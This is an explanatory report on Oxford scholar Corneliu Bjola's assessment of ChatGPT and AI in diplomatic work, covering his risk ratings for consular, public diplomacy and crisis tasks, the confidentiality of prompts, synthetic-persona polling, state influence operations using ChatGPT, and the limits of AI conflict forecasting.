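# Corneliu Bjola on generative AI and ChatGPT in diplomatic practice

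## Who Bjola is and how he sorts diplomatic tasks by risk

Corneliu Bjola is Professor of Digital Diplomacy at the University of Oxford, where he heads the Oxford Digital Diplomacy Research Group. He uses the term "digital diplomacy" for the work that foreign ministries and international organisations do with digital technology. His staff profile, the Oxford Department of International Development's *Corneliu Bjola*, lists several books on the subject, including a 2018 volume on countering online propaganda and *The Oxford Handbook of Digital Diplomacy* (2024), which he co-edited. He has also run training for ministries or diplomatic academies in thirteen countries, including Britain, Germany, Saudi Arabia and Honduras. In *Diplomacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a paper written before ChatGPT's release for the Elcano Royal Institute, a think tank in Madrid, Bjola assessed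 what AI could contribute to consular services, crisis management, public diplomacy and negotiations.

### What a language model does, and what a foreign ministry does

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is a service built on such models. *AI for Diplomats*, a primer from Harvard's Belfer Center, compares the basic operation of an LLM to autocomplete in an email program. Given a stretch of text, the model predicts the next token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark), adds it, and predicts again.

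Training has three stages. The model first processes billions of words and learns how tokens fit together. Developers then give it many examples of good answers to the kinds of request it will receive. Finally, people rate different answers, and further training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. The model has no memory of a conversation, so the service resends the earlier messages with every new one, along with the company's instructions and sometimes documents from a database.

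A likely continuation of a text is not always true, and a false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Anything a ministry official types also becomes input to a system that someone else may be running.

LLMs are only one kind of AI. In older machine-learning systems, people choose the variables, such as a country's income or its record of past incidents, and the software looks for patterns that predict an outcome. Bjola's ratings cover both kinds, and several of his examples involve the older one.

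A foreign ministry conducts a government's foreign relations through a headquarters at home and embassies and consulates abroad. Much of the work is dull. Delcker wrote in *Where AI Can Replace Diplomats—and Where It Shouldn't* (2023) that junior diplomats spend hours looking for potential partners in the host country, following local news and social media, and compiling reports for the capital.

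Consular affairs are the services a ministry gives to its citizens abroad and to visa applicants. At Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), they include emergency travel documents, notarial services and loans to get stranded people home. The minister Hamish Falconer put the volume at over 400,000 requests in the last full financial year, in a written answer of March 2026 reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Diplomatic Service* (2026).

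Public diplomacy faces the other way, towards foreigners: it is a government's effort to understand and influence how foreign publics see its country.

### His statements since ChatGPT's release

Bjola has spoken or written about AI and technology in diplomacy on at least six public occasions since ChatGPT appeared.

- On 24 October 2023 he gave evidence to the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee with three other witnesses. The transcript, the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), is the source for his risk levels.
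- In 2024 he and Ilan Manor, a frequent co-author, published an article in the journal *Place Branding and Public Diplomacy*. It sets out three scenarios for generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images, sound or video.
- On 25 June 2024 he gave a fifteen-minute talk entitled "CHATGPT: the End of Diplomacy As We Know It?" at a United Nations University webinar. According to the abstract in the university's *Generative AI and Diplomacy* (2024), the subject was how diplomatic work could become faster and more efficient but also less dependent on human expertise.
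- On Tuesday 17 September, a date that fits 2024, he sat on a panel about trust in AI in Geneva, one of the Geneva Graduate Institute's *Tech Diplomacy Talks*.
- On 11 November 2025 he published *Technology diplomacy and transforming the global order* (2025), in which he observes that new AI models emerge every month while treaties take years to negotiate. The article is about who governs technology. It contains no advice on using ChatGPT inside a ministry.
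- On 10 February 2026, a date given by OxTalks, he spoke at St Cross College, Oxford, about his own career. The announcement in the Oxford Digital Scholarship Society's *OxDSS Public Talks Series* presents that career as a struggle with blind spots, the first of which was to underestimate digital technology.

Another text has a misleading date. In February 2024 the Center on Public Diplomacy at the University of Southern California posted Bjola's *Diplomacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). An editor's note credits an earlier version to the Elcano Royal Institute, and the passages on consular work, crises, public diplomacy and trade talks match the 2019 paper almost word for word, as do both case studies. Because the text largely dates from 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released, and does not mention ChatGPT, it is not evidence of Bjola's view of it.

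### Two questions and three levels

The committee first asked which uses of AI would improve the work of the Foreign Office. Bjola answered with two criteria. One is risk, meaning where AI is safer to use given the consequences of a mistake. The other is value added, meaning what AI could contribute that would be better than what the ministry has now.

He then called consular affairs low-risk and public diplomacy medium-risk. He said only that things "could be risky" in crisis management. The phrase "potentially high risk" comes from his department's summary of the hearing, *Corneliu Bjola gives evidence on use of AI in diplomacy at UK parliament*.

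Bjola offered no scores and no rule for combining the two answers. In practice, risk determines the ranking, because all three areas meet the other test. Each takes up a lot of staff time or involves information that a ministry benefits from having sooner. How much a given ministry would gain is a separate question. At a Harvard seminar summarised in the Belfer Center's *AI and Diplomacy*, he pointed to the gap in power between countries with advanced AI capabilities and those still developing them, and to the growing complexity of the data systems involved.

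#### Consular affairs

Bjola's 2019 paper gives the example of an invented consulate, which fits the first level well. For five years the consulate has faced uneven demand for emergency passports, visas and business certificates. A backlog has grown, the consulate's reputation has suffered, and relations with the ministry at home are tense. An AI system trained on those five years of data forecasts peaks in May, August and December. It is right about May and August but wrong about December. With updated data its forecasts improve, and the ministry introduces the system at other consulates.

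The December mistake would presumably mean a few weeks of idle staff or long queues, after which new data would improve the forecast, though the paper gives no figure. Bjola made the same point to the MPs about consular work in general, which he said is repetitive, ties up many people, and allows mistakes to be corrected. The software is valuable because it finds variations in demand by place, time and type of applicant that officers would find hard to see.

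Britain now uses an LLM in consular work, though this is not one of Bjola's cases. The FCDO receives about 100,000 written consular enquiries a year, on matters such as lost passports and marriage overseas, and manual replies could take several days. Apolitical's *Consular Digital Triage* describes a system in which an LLM matches each enquiry to a template that staff have written and approved. This speeds up replies and limits the harm from errors, since the model can pick the wrong template but cannot make one up.

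Even so, "low risk" describes routine consular work better than consular work as a whole. Besides the 400,000 requests, Falconer counted more than 20,000 people a year who receive tailored assistance, and mentioned ministers' meetings with the families of Britons detained abroad. Bad advice to one of those families may do irreversible harm. Bjola allowed for such cases in 2019, when he described consular decisions as routine and procedural "except for crisis situations".

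#### Public diplomacy

The second case study in the 2019 paper concerns an embassy in Madrid with £25,000 to spend on one campaign. It can promote educational exchanges for Spanish students, advertise the military relationship with Spain, or court Spanish investors. An AI system first uses social media data to gauge how much interest each topic attracts and whether the reaction is positive, negative or neutral. It then tries to work out whether the message, the format or particular influencers drive that interest. Last, it simulates the three campaigns to estimate which would have the most effect.

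Bjola told the committee that an embassy team could do this work by hand, but AI would do it more effectively. In a tense period, he said, it is better to know how people see your country today than in a week or a month. He had said in 2019 that such systems would compete with the digital diplomats who do this job and could gradually automate most of it, which ministries short of money might welcome.

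Bjola did not explain at the hearing why he rates public diplomacy as medium risk rather than low. The only danger he described was to confidentiality, because text that an official enters into ChatGPT goes to servers the ministry does not control. The Madrid case suggests another reason, though this is an inference and not his argument. If the system misreads Spanish opinion, the embassy loses £25,000, which it can survive. But the public it is trying to win over would also see a clumsy campaign about military ties, and that impression is harder to correct than a mistake on a consular form.

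#### Crisis management

Foreign ministries had told Bjola that they wanted enough warning to prepare if a particular tension was likely to explode. The US State Department has a tool of roughly this kind, the Violence Against Civilians Model, though this example is again not Bjola's. According to the Belfer Center primer, the model estimates the risk of mass killings in each country from public political, economic and social data, and helps officials decide where to put resources for early warning and prevention.

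Crisis work may score highest of the three on value, because no team of analysts can watch every country with equal attention, but it scores worst on risk. A false alarm sends people and money to the wrong place, a missed warning can lead to deaths, and neither error can be corrected in the next year's forecast, as it could be in consular work. The State Department tool illustrates these stakes, while Bjola himself spoke of the political damage an error can do. He also saw more danger in the response than in the warning, because officials have to account for what they did and cannot do so if nobody knows how the system reached its result.

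The high rating therefore applies mainly to choosing what to do, and much less to the monitoring that comes before it, so it is not a ban. Risk also varies within tasks lower on the scale. Reading what Spaniards post about a country is safer than replying to them, although both are public diplomacy. A ministry would miss these differences if it applied Bjola's two questions to whole departments, so they work better on single tasks.

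#### What the ratings rest on, and what they omit

The 2019 paper had already contrasted consular and crisis work by how structured their decisions are. Consular officers follow stable procedures and need not treat each case as new. Crisis decisions are only semi-structured, because ministries have plans but events often depart from them. Citing a study by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Bjola wrote that AI systems may fail spectacularly when a task differs even slightly from those they were trained for. This supports the risk scale better than the severity of mistakes alone, since errors in a crisis are both more likely and more serious.

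Bjola's scale does not include negotiation. Michael Ambühl, a former Swiss state secretary for foreign affairs, covered that subject at the hearing and drew his own conclusions. Bjola had assessed negotiation in 2019, using the same test of how structured a task is. He saw promise in IBM's Cognitive Trade Advisor, which answers negotiators' questions about rules of origin, the criteria that determine a product's nationality for customs purposes. He was more cautious about climate talks, where the data are open to dispute and negotiators have to rely more on human judgement.

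### Why the ratings will change

Liam Byrne, who chaired the session, asked whether there was yet any consensus on which diplomatic functions belonged in which risk bracket. Bjola replied that AI is not static. He said that what people fear about it today will be "common sense" in two years, and that the perception of risk will have changed in five years. His reasons were that the technology will be different and that people will have got used to it, as they got used to social media and to Zoom despite worries about confidentiality.

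Those reasons are not equally strong. If systems become more accurate or easier to explain, mistakes become less likely, which justifies a lower risk rating. Familiarity changes only how risky a tool feels, and a draft is no safer because an official has stopped worrying about where it goes. Bjola's wording was about perception, and he said of public diplomacy that ministries were under pressure to use the tools "because the risk has been accepted". His forecast is best read as a prediction of what ministries will tolerate. Each ministry would still have to reassess, for each task, whether the risk is justified.

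Bjola's forecast about AI use, whose five-year mark falls in October 2028, has held up well so far. In September 2025, almost two years after the hearing, the minister Seema Malhotra told Parliament that the Foreign Office had spent the past year using AI for translation, document classification and data analysis to support policy and consular teams (Parallel Parliament, *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, 2025). The Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025) describes AI as now central to diplomatic work, drafting speeches, analysing video of UN Security Council debates and triaging consular emails. None of these uses involves choosing a response to a crisis, the step Bjola thought most dangerous in 2023.

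## Drafting, public communication and disinformation

An embassy press officer writing a social media post about a minister's visit can paste the briefing note into ChatGPT, ask for fifty words in a friendly tone, and have a usable draft within seconds. The post is public, but the note may contain sensitive details, such as the name of a local contact or what the minister hopes to get from the trip.

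### Where the text goes

Bjola had this kind of case in mind when he warned the Foreign Affairs Committee about servers outside a ministry's control. He said the servers belong to OpenAI or some other organisation, so officials have to be very careful about what they create with ChatGPT. The danger lies in the material an official supplies to produce a post, which is sent again with every new message in the conversation. This is easy to underrate because the finished post is harmless.

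A case from October 2026 supports Bjola's premise that an AI company can read what its customers type. OpenAI banned accounts behind a covert Russian campaign in Latin America whose operators had written internal reports with ChatGPT. The reports discussed wage scales and whom to hire and fire, according to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026). OpenAI's researchers concluded from them that the operators probably controlled a supposed think tank rather than merely working for it. This was an investigation into abuse, and nothing in it suggests that OpenAI routinely reads ministries' prompts.

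How much this matters depends on who runs the server and on what terms. An official with a personal account on the public service has accepted the company's standard terms. A ministry with an enterprise contract can negotiate its own, and the provider may promise to delete text after a set period, store it in a particular country, and not train new models on it. The text still leaves the ministry, which has to trust the provider to keep those promises.

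A ministry can avoid relying on an outside company by running a model on its own computers, because some developers publish models that anyone can download and run. Fredheim and Pamment (2025), in *Assessing the risks and opportunities posed by AI-enhanced influence operations*, treat such models as a danger because propagandists who host their own avoid the content checks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build into theirs. The same independence protects a ministry's secrets, but the ministry must then pay for the hardware, keep the model up to date and catch misuse by its own staff.

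A simpler protection for the embassy's post is to leave out the note and paste only facts the embassy is about to publish anyway. That would not help with a confidential briefing, because the sensitive facts are its content.

### Whether the draft is right

Michael Ambühl, Bjola's fellow witness, gave the evidence on hallucination at the hearing, and Bjola did not bring it up. Ambühl's consulting company had studied digital tools for negotiation at the Swiss foreign ministry's request.

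Ambühl's team asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, to draft a Human Rights Council resolution on human rights and the environment. He thought the draft was very well done, except for one false reference to an International Labour Organization (ILO) convention. For fun, the team then asked for a resolution on human rights and railway workers. That text also read well, although Ambühl noted that railway workers do not need special human rights protection.

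Two other drafts concerned the six Arab Gulf states, Iran and Iraq. One was a cooperation charter, which the team could compare with a text that negotiators had produced. The AI version was more detailed but a little less creative. The other was a memorandum on nuclear cooperation. Experts at the Swiss ministry found no mistakes in it but thought it was not very creative or specific.

The most disappointing result came in Ambühl's own field, the settlement of disputes between Switzerland and the European Union. The AI offered nothing new except what he gave it. When he pointed it to an article he had written, it copied his ideas. It also advised care because Swiss voters would have the final say in a referendum, advice he found rather banal.

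One team ran these few trials on a 2023 model, without a scoring system. Models have improved a great deal since, so the trials don't show how often a current one makes mistakes. They are more useful as a list of what can go wrong. Anyone can look up an ILO convention, but a ministry that checked only for hallucinations would have accepted both the railway resolution and the Swiss text. The resolution may have contained no false statements, but nobody needed it, and the Swiss text was useless.

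Ambühl's rule of thumb was to use AI only for topics in which he is an expert and knows more than it does, because wrong statements are otherwise hard to detect. The rule is sensible, but it excludes those who would gain most from the help, such as a newly posted press officer who knows little about Spanish politics. Followed strictly, it lets officials use AI to save writing time but not to make up for limited knowledge of a country. An embassy could loosen the rule by having a colleague who knows the subject check the draft.

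### What a check can miss

Scholars of public diplomacy have raised another objection, which would hold even if every sentence in a draft were true. A language model condenses many possible answers into one, often without sources, and its wording sounds equally confident whatever the evidence. The answer may be uncertain because the model picked one of several likely wordings, or because the facts themselves are unsettled, as they were early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when nobody was sure whether the virus was airborne. The reader cannot see either kind of uncertainty in the text. Diplomats need to know who disagrees and why, because they negotiate over those disagreements.

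Leaving out uncertainty can have enormous consequences. In 2002 the American and British governments published intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, and inquiries after the invasion found no such weapons. An independent British review concluded that nobody had deliberately distorted the British report. But the secret assessments had included uncertainties that the public version left out or did not make clear enough.

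Human checking only partly answers this objection, because when a draft leaves out a point of view, the reviewer has no sentence to query. The press officer could ask for three rival readings of Spanish opinion, with the evidence for each. That would restore some of the disagreement, but she would still need to know whether those were the right three readings.

The Iraq example also shows that officials were cutting caveats long before they had AI. The new problem is that an AI-written draft may never have included them. This matters more for a briefing than for a fifty-word post, which has to settle on one message anyway.

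### "Cambridge Analytica on steroids"

At the hearing, Bjola used his strongest language when discussing manipulation. Asked about the dangers of widespread AI use, he said "we are already there" and spoke of "Cambridge Analytica on steroids". Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that claimed it could determine people's personality traits from their Facebook data. Tech Policy Press' *Study Suggests We Should Worry About Political Microtargeting Powered by Generative AI* traces today's fears about AI-targeted campaigns to that claim.

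The method Bjola had in mind uses synthetic personas and needs no Facebook data. A synthetic persona is a simulated person with a set demographic profile, whose answers a language model generates. A campaign might describe a 45-year-old woman, including her ethnicity, income and education, and ask the model how she would respond to a slogan. With enough profiles in the right proportions, the campaign can simulate a poll to test different messages. It would still have to find real people who fit the profile to deliver the most successful message to them.

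According to Bjola, researchers had done this with ChatGPT in a paper published that February and predicted past American elections better than surveys did. He concluded that the technique cuts costs and "democratises" the tailoring of political messages, because anyone who can program a little can use it. Bob Seely, one of the MPs, objected that he saw no evidence of AI being used meaningfully in elections. Bjola replied that the paper showed the potential was there.

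#### The paper behind the claim

Bjola did not give a title, but he probably meant *Out of One, Many*, which Argyle, Busby and colleagues published on 21 February 2023, since the date and subject fit. The paper used GPT-3, a model from 2020, not ChatGPT.

The team took real people's answers to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a large academic survey, from 2012, 2016 and 2020. They turned each person's answers into a short first-person backstory covering race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, churchgoing and a few other traits. For each election, they then measured how likely GPT-3 was to complete a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for..." with the Republican or the Democrat. The table gives the Republican's share of the two-party vote. The official results are added here because the paper does not compare its personas with them.

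| Election | GPT-3 personas | ANES respondents | Official result | Personas that voted like their human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 (Romney) | 39.1% | 40.4% | 48.0% | 85% |
| 2016 (Trump) | 43.2% | 47.7% | 48.9% | 87% |
| 2020 (Trump) | 47.2% | 41.2% | 47.7% | 89% |

The agreement is impressive, but it does not support what Bjola told the MPs. A persona succeeded if its vote matched the one its human counterpart had reported to the ANES, so a perfect score meant reproducing the survey exactly. The personas came closer than the survey to the official results in 2020 but were further off in 2012 and 2016. Those two earlier elections also did not test whether the personas could predict a result, because GPT-3's training text ran to 2019.

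Bjola also said that a campaign no longer needs the survey, but this study needed one because the personas' backstories came from survey respondents. The method was weakest for pure independents, the voters a campaign would most want help with. Their personas matched their counterparts 53% of the time in 2020, little better than chance, compared with 97% for strong partisans in all three years.

His point about cost is better supported. In another part of the study, GPT-3 listed four words to describe each party, as human respondents had done, for $29 in model fees. Readers judged 61.2% of its lists to be human-written, compared with 61.7% of the lists people had written. Argyle and colleagues raised the same worry as Bjola, warning that models this faithful could help someone target groups for misinformation, manipulation or fraud. But their paper does not contain the result he cited for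 it.

#### Later uses of the method

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, ChatGPT personas rated how warmly they felt towards eleven social and political groups, and their average ratings came close to those in the ANES. But personas could match the averages while agreeing with one another far more than real people do, and a campaign looking for a persuadable minority needs to know how much opinions vary.

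The New Statesman (2026) reports that in March Axios cited a figure on how many people trust their doctors and nurses. The figure came from Aaru, a New York start-up that polls AI-generated personas instead of people. An embassy that follows the local press could report such a figure home as public opinion.

A ministry that wants to simulate foreign audiences faces a further problem, because both academic tests used American respondents. Argyle and colleagues say that researchers must establish a model's accuracy for each subject before relying on it. The embassy in Madrid would therefore have to survey Spaniards before it could trust a model's simulation of them.

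### What propagandists have done with ChatGPT

Fredheim and Pamment share Bjola's concern about cost and tailoring. They expect language models to produce large amounts of persuasive, tailored content and to make campaigns with fake accounts easier to run. UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) summarises a warning in the journal *Science* that large numbers of personas, here meaning accounts that pose as people online, could infiltrate online groups and make it seem that everyone agrees.

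The best recent evidence comes from the investigation that exposed the Russian operators' wage scales. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers the Russian campaign and an Iranian one.

The Russians ran a "Social Research Center" that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It hired local people who wrote much of what it published and, as far as OpenAI could tell, did not know whom they worked for. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for fake recordings. But NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that they mostly used it for reports to their superiors. In one fake recording, released during protests in Bolivia in May, a supposed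 employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to shut off the supply to La Paz, and the government had to issue a denial.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and draft the pitches to editors. They also generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone liked or answered.

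OpenAI rates such campaigns from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, based on how many platforms a campaign affects, whether it reaches mainstream media, and whether it leads to a policy response or a call to violence. It gave the Russian campaign a 5. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports scores of 4 for the Iranian articles and 2 for the Iranian comments. The Record reported that in 2024 none of the operations OpenAI had caught scored higher than 2.

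This partly supports Bjola's warning. AI made the work easier, especially for Iranians writing in English. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* had found that AI-assisted campaigns were getting faster and larger while their quality stayed low, but the Iranian articles were good enough for editors to publish. However, the reported successes came from getting stories into real news outlets, and none relied on simulated voters or personally tailored messages. OpenAI said the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

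Tailored manipulation would be harder to detect, however. OpenAI can study only what passes through its own service, so it cannot see the prompts of a propagandist who hosts their own model. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that the Breakout Scale works poorly for operations that do not need wide exposure. A message aimed at a few thousand wavering voters, which is what Bjola feared, would score low even if it changed their votes. A high score shows that a story spread but does not show that people believed it. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

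### AI as a defence

Bjola also told the MPs that AI tools perform "to a certain extent" against disinformation and add value there, and that Britain and Canada were already using them. He gave no example or results. Hybrid CoE's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026) likewise describes an opportunity to use AI in countermeasures, alongside the threat from hostile states.

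The more promising use is probably detection. Software can group near-identical posts in several languages and alert an embassy to a false story before it spreads widely. Bjola recommends this kind of monitoring for public diplomacy in general. Rebuttal is harder to delegate. A monitoring system might have detected how fast the La Paz recording was spreading, but only someone inside the Bolivian government could know whether there was a plan to cut off the water. Ambühl's rule applies here, since whoever signs the denial has to know more than the model.

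## Analysing and forecasting crises with AI

Brendan O'Hara, an MP on the Foreign Affairs Committee, asked Bjola how well AI could predict a conflict and whether governments might abdicate their responsibility to it in a crisis. Bjola, who had been in Rome the week before, described a tool the Italian foreign ministry was developing there to forecast conflicts from the news. He explained how a warning gets from the data to a decision.

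### The news that goes in

The Italian tool was meant to draw on two databases with news from 194 countries. The Oxford Department of International Development later wrote that Italy was already using such a databank. Bjola described a tool still in development, so his account covers the ministry's plans but doesn't show how well the tool works.

Bjola warned that a tool given only English-language news misses part of what is happening, and he wanted local reports included. A local paper may cover a strike in a provincial town for weeks before a foreign correspondent writes about it, so an English-only tool would tend to give late warnings. The delay would also vary by country, since English-language media follow some countries far more closely than others.

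Bjola had asked the Italians which Chinese stories they used, because the Chinese state controls the press, but he did not tell the MPs their answer. Censorship is a harder problem than thin coverage because a government has most reason to suppress news of unrest when unrest is spreading. The tool may therefore produce its lowest risk scores just as the danger rises. Adding more official newspapers would repeat the error.

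Other data can fill some of the gap. Pokhriyal and Koebe, in *AI-assisted diplomatic decision-making during crises*, point to studies that used social media and satellite images to establish what was happening. But they warn that the parties to a crisis may deliberately obscure their signals, and that governments nearly always have to decide with incomplete information.

### Why a protest in Kosovo counts for more

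The tool then has to turn events into probabilities. Bjola said that a protest in Paris alarms few people, because protests are frequent there and the government usually controls them well. A similar protest in Kosovo is alarming because the context is different. The tool therefore needs numerical weights that set how much each event adds to the estimated risk.

In an invented example, a large protest scores 10 points, which the ministry multiplies by 0.2 in Paris and by 2 in Kosovo. The protest then scores 2 points in Paris and 20 in Kosovo, so only the one in Kosovo would exceed an alert threshold of 15.

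Bjola called such weights subjective. He said software does not necessarily supply them, and a ministry has to get them from people who know the country and then agree on them. So two ministries with the same news and the same software could get different warnings. Weights also go out of date, and a low weight for Paris would delay the warning about an unusual protest there. A ministry that closed embassies because it had a forecasting tool would lose the people who keep the weights right.

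This step is harder with an LLM. An LLM also has billions of weights, but training sets their values and none of them stands for "a protest in Kosovo", so an expert who thinks the model overrates such protests has no single weight to lower. She can add background to the request and see whether the answer changes, but this gives her much looser control.

### What a 90% warning tells a ministry

Bjola then imagined a forecast of a 90% probability that something bad will happen in country X next week. The ministry would still have to choose a response, such as sending more staff, helping its citizens there, alerting other governments or trying to build a coalition. Bjola said that humans, not AI, would make that choice.

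A probability alone isn't enough to choose a response, because the right response also depends on what bad event is forecast and how much harm being wrong would do. Calling the embassy is worthwhile even if the probability is only 10%. A public evacuation might be a mistake even at 90% if it convinced both sides that war was certain.

Officials also need to know what a 90% figure measures. A software supplier might advertise that its tool catches 90% of crises, which sounds similar but is a detection rate. An example invented for this report shows the difference. A tool monitors 194 countries in a week when 2 have a crisis. It catches 90% of crises and raises false alarms in 5% of calm countries.

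On average, the tool will raise 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 true alarms and, across the 192 calm countries, 0.05 × 192 = 9.6 false ones. About 16% of the alarms (1.8 of 11.4) will be real. The table shows what happens if the supplier improves one of the two rates.

| Invented tool | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of crises, false alarms in 5% of calm countries | 1.8 | 9.6 | 16% |
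| Catches 100% of crises, false alarms in 5% of calm countries | 2.0 | 9.6 | 17% |
| Catches 90% of crises, false alarms in 1% of calm countries | 1.8 | 1.9 | 48% |

Even a tool that caught every crisis would barely do better, because calm countries vastly outnumber the others and would still account for most of the alarms. The original tool is still useful because it cuts the list from 194 countries to about 11, each about fifteen times as likely to be in crisis as a country picked at random. An analyst can work through 11 countries in a week. But a ministry that acted on every alarm without checking would respond to a nonexistent crisis five times out of six.

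A stated probability of 90%, by contrast, means that nine in ten of the warnings with that label will come true, if the tool's probabilities are accurate. Forecasters call this kind of accuracy calibration. In the example, the tool should label an average alarm about 16%.

A ministry can test a tool's calibration by recording every warning given a 90% probability and counting how many come true, but this takes time. If the ministry receives one such warning a month, one good year would prove very little, because a tool whose "90%" warnings come true only 75% of the time would still get ten or more out of twelve right in about four years out of ten.

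### Who has to explain the decision

Bjola told the MPs that when policymakers ask an official why she pursued a particular option, she cannot answer, "Because the machine told me to do that." His point concerns both explainability and accountability. Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why an AI system reached its result. Accountability is people's duty to give reasons for their decisions and answer for the consequences. The two are connected because an official who relies on a result without knowing the reasons for it cannot give those reasons to policymakers.

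The problem is worse for advice than for warnings, as Bjola also thought. Staff can check a tool's warning of violence in Kosovo by phoning the embassy and looking for their own evidence. But if the tool recommends recalling the ambassador, they can only assess its reasoning, because nobody can observe what would have happened had the ambassador stayed.

An LLM will write out reasons for its answer on request, but those reasons are also generated text. They can sound convincing without describing how the model arrived at its answer, and they may contain hallucinations. An official can still use them as a list of claims to check. If she verifies the claims and finds the argument sound, she can defend the decision on that argument, regardless of how the model reached its answer.

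Bjola distinguished between AI informing decisions and driving them. AI informs a decision when it provides material to decision makers, who then reach an answer with the help of experts who know the context. It drives a decision when it removes the human from the process. Bjola thought this might happen in low-risk work but was unlikely in a major crisis, and he said the choice was up to policymakers.

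Real uses will often fall somewhere between the two. In the invented example, officials study the 11 flagged countries and decide what to do about each, so AI informs those decisions. But nobody looks at the other 183, so the tool in effect determines where officials pay attention, and about ten crises a year go unnoticed. Checking a few random unflagged countries each week would give the ministry some idea of what it was missing.

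Time pressure can also lead AI to drive decisions rather than inform them. In December 2025 the Belfer Center said AI was already detecting early signs of conflict for diplomats, and expected such capabilities to shorten reaction times over the next five years. It urged the US State Department to build predictive dashboards. An official with ten minutes to approve a recommendation is formally in charge but has no time to question the data or the weights.

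### Describing, predicting and prescribing

Bjola had set out a fuller scheme in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release, in *Artificial Intelligence and Diplomatic Crisis Management* (Bjola, 2022). The paper starts from two ideas of the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz. The "fog of war" is the poor quality of information in wartime. "Friction" is the effect of chance and surprise, which makes even simple things difficult. Bjola argued that better information can reduce the fog but cannot eliminate friction.

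For diplomats, uncertainty comes mostly from the signals that governments send one another. They want to know where other governments stand on sanctions, military aid or peace talks, how firm those positions are, and what might change them. Some governments have no settled position, and Bjola cites Germany's conflicting statements about weapons for Ukraine as an example. Others lie, as Russian officials did when they denied planning an invasion.

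He divided the possible uses of AI into three:

- Descriptive analysis asks what is happening. A ministry might track how far the positions of Ukraine's supporters agree.
- Predictive analysis asks what will happen, such as whether a particular country will support an EU ban on Russian oil and gas, and on what conditions.
- Prescriptive analysis asks what the ministry should do. It might consider whether to lead an effort to lift the Russian blockade of Ukrainian grain, and how that would affect unity in the EU and NATO.

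These uses become progressively harder because the data get worse. Descriptions draw on decisions that governments have already taken, while predictions and recommendations depend on decisions that nobody has taken yet. Bjola therefore wanted ministries to develop the uses in order of difficulty and apply the lessons of each to the next.

Bjola built only the descriptive part. On 14 July 2022 he collected 3,985 tweets from 28 accounts of foreign ministries, ministers and international organisations, and kept the 729 that mentioned Ukraine. He also gives a limit of 75 tweets per account, which would allow only 2,100, so the figures are inconsistent. His software grouped the tweets by theme, mapped which words occurred together and classified the emotions they expressed.

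The dominant theme was support for Ukraine, which was strong but expressed in generic terms. Food security was a marginal topic. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, stood out for using words about reconstruction and investment, and NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, for words about defence and deterrence. Sadness and anger were the most common emotions.

A diplomat who followed the war would have known most of this already. The benefit would have to come from speed or from noticing small shifts across many governments, and Bjola tested neither. He acknowledged that the data set was small and contained only tweets, and that the techniques were conventional. He also said that someone should compare the tool's speed and accuracy with those of experts given the same task.

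The scheme has held up better than the techniques. An LLM can do far more than count words in tweets. It can read whole statements in many languages and summarise how a government's position has changed. It can also answer prescriptive questions as readily as descriptive ones, so a ministry can easily ignore Bjola's order and ask what to do about the grain blockade without first checking whether the model has described it correctly.

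Bjola's general model sets aside part of the data, usually 30%, to test software trained on the rest. LLMs are harder to test on past crises because their training data may already include the outcomes, just as GPT-3's could have included the results of the 2012 and 2016 elections. A fair test therefore needs events that happened after the training data was collected.

### Digital diplomatic intelligence

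A later article, *First contact* (2025), calls this kind of work digital diplomatic intelligence, defined as the digital analysis of very large data sets to reduce diplomats' uncertainty about world politics and give them timely guidance for decisions. Bjola's publication list at Oxford omits the article, but IDEAS/RePEc, an index of economics and related research, credits it to him and Ilan Manor. It appeared in the same journal issue as their three scenarios for generative AI.

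According to a summary by Rauhut Kompaniets in a magazine on place branding, Bjola and Manor want AI to support policy design as well as risk assessment, on three conditions: good data, sound algorithms and ethical collaboration. Bjola had also described data and algorithms to the MPs as the two components of AI. According to the article, ministries face organisational as well as technical obstacles.

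"Guidance" in the definition could mean either a briefing on what other governments are doing or advice on how to respond, which Bjola had treated in 2022 as a much harder task. A ministry that set up a digital intelligence unit would still have to specify which it wanted.

### Rare events and secret plans

Michael Ambühl, the former Swiss diplomat at the hearing, doubted that AI could forecast the events ministries fear most. He said a sensible prediction needs a lot of data and usually a pattern, and that neither exists for a Russian nuclear attack. He spoke of only one nuclear attack in history. There have been two, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, which is still too few to show a pattern.

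His other example was the Hamas attack on Israel, which had happened less than three weeks before the hearing. He said a machine could never precisely predict something planned in such secrecy. In cases like these he would rather trust good human analysis, and he praised a commentator in that day's Financial Times.

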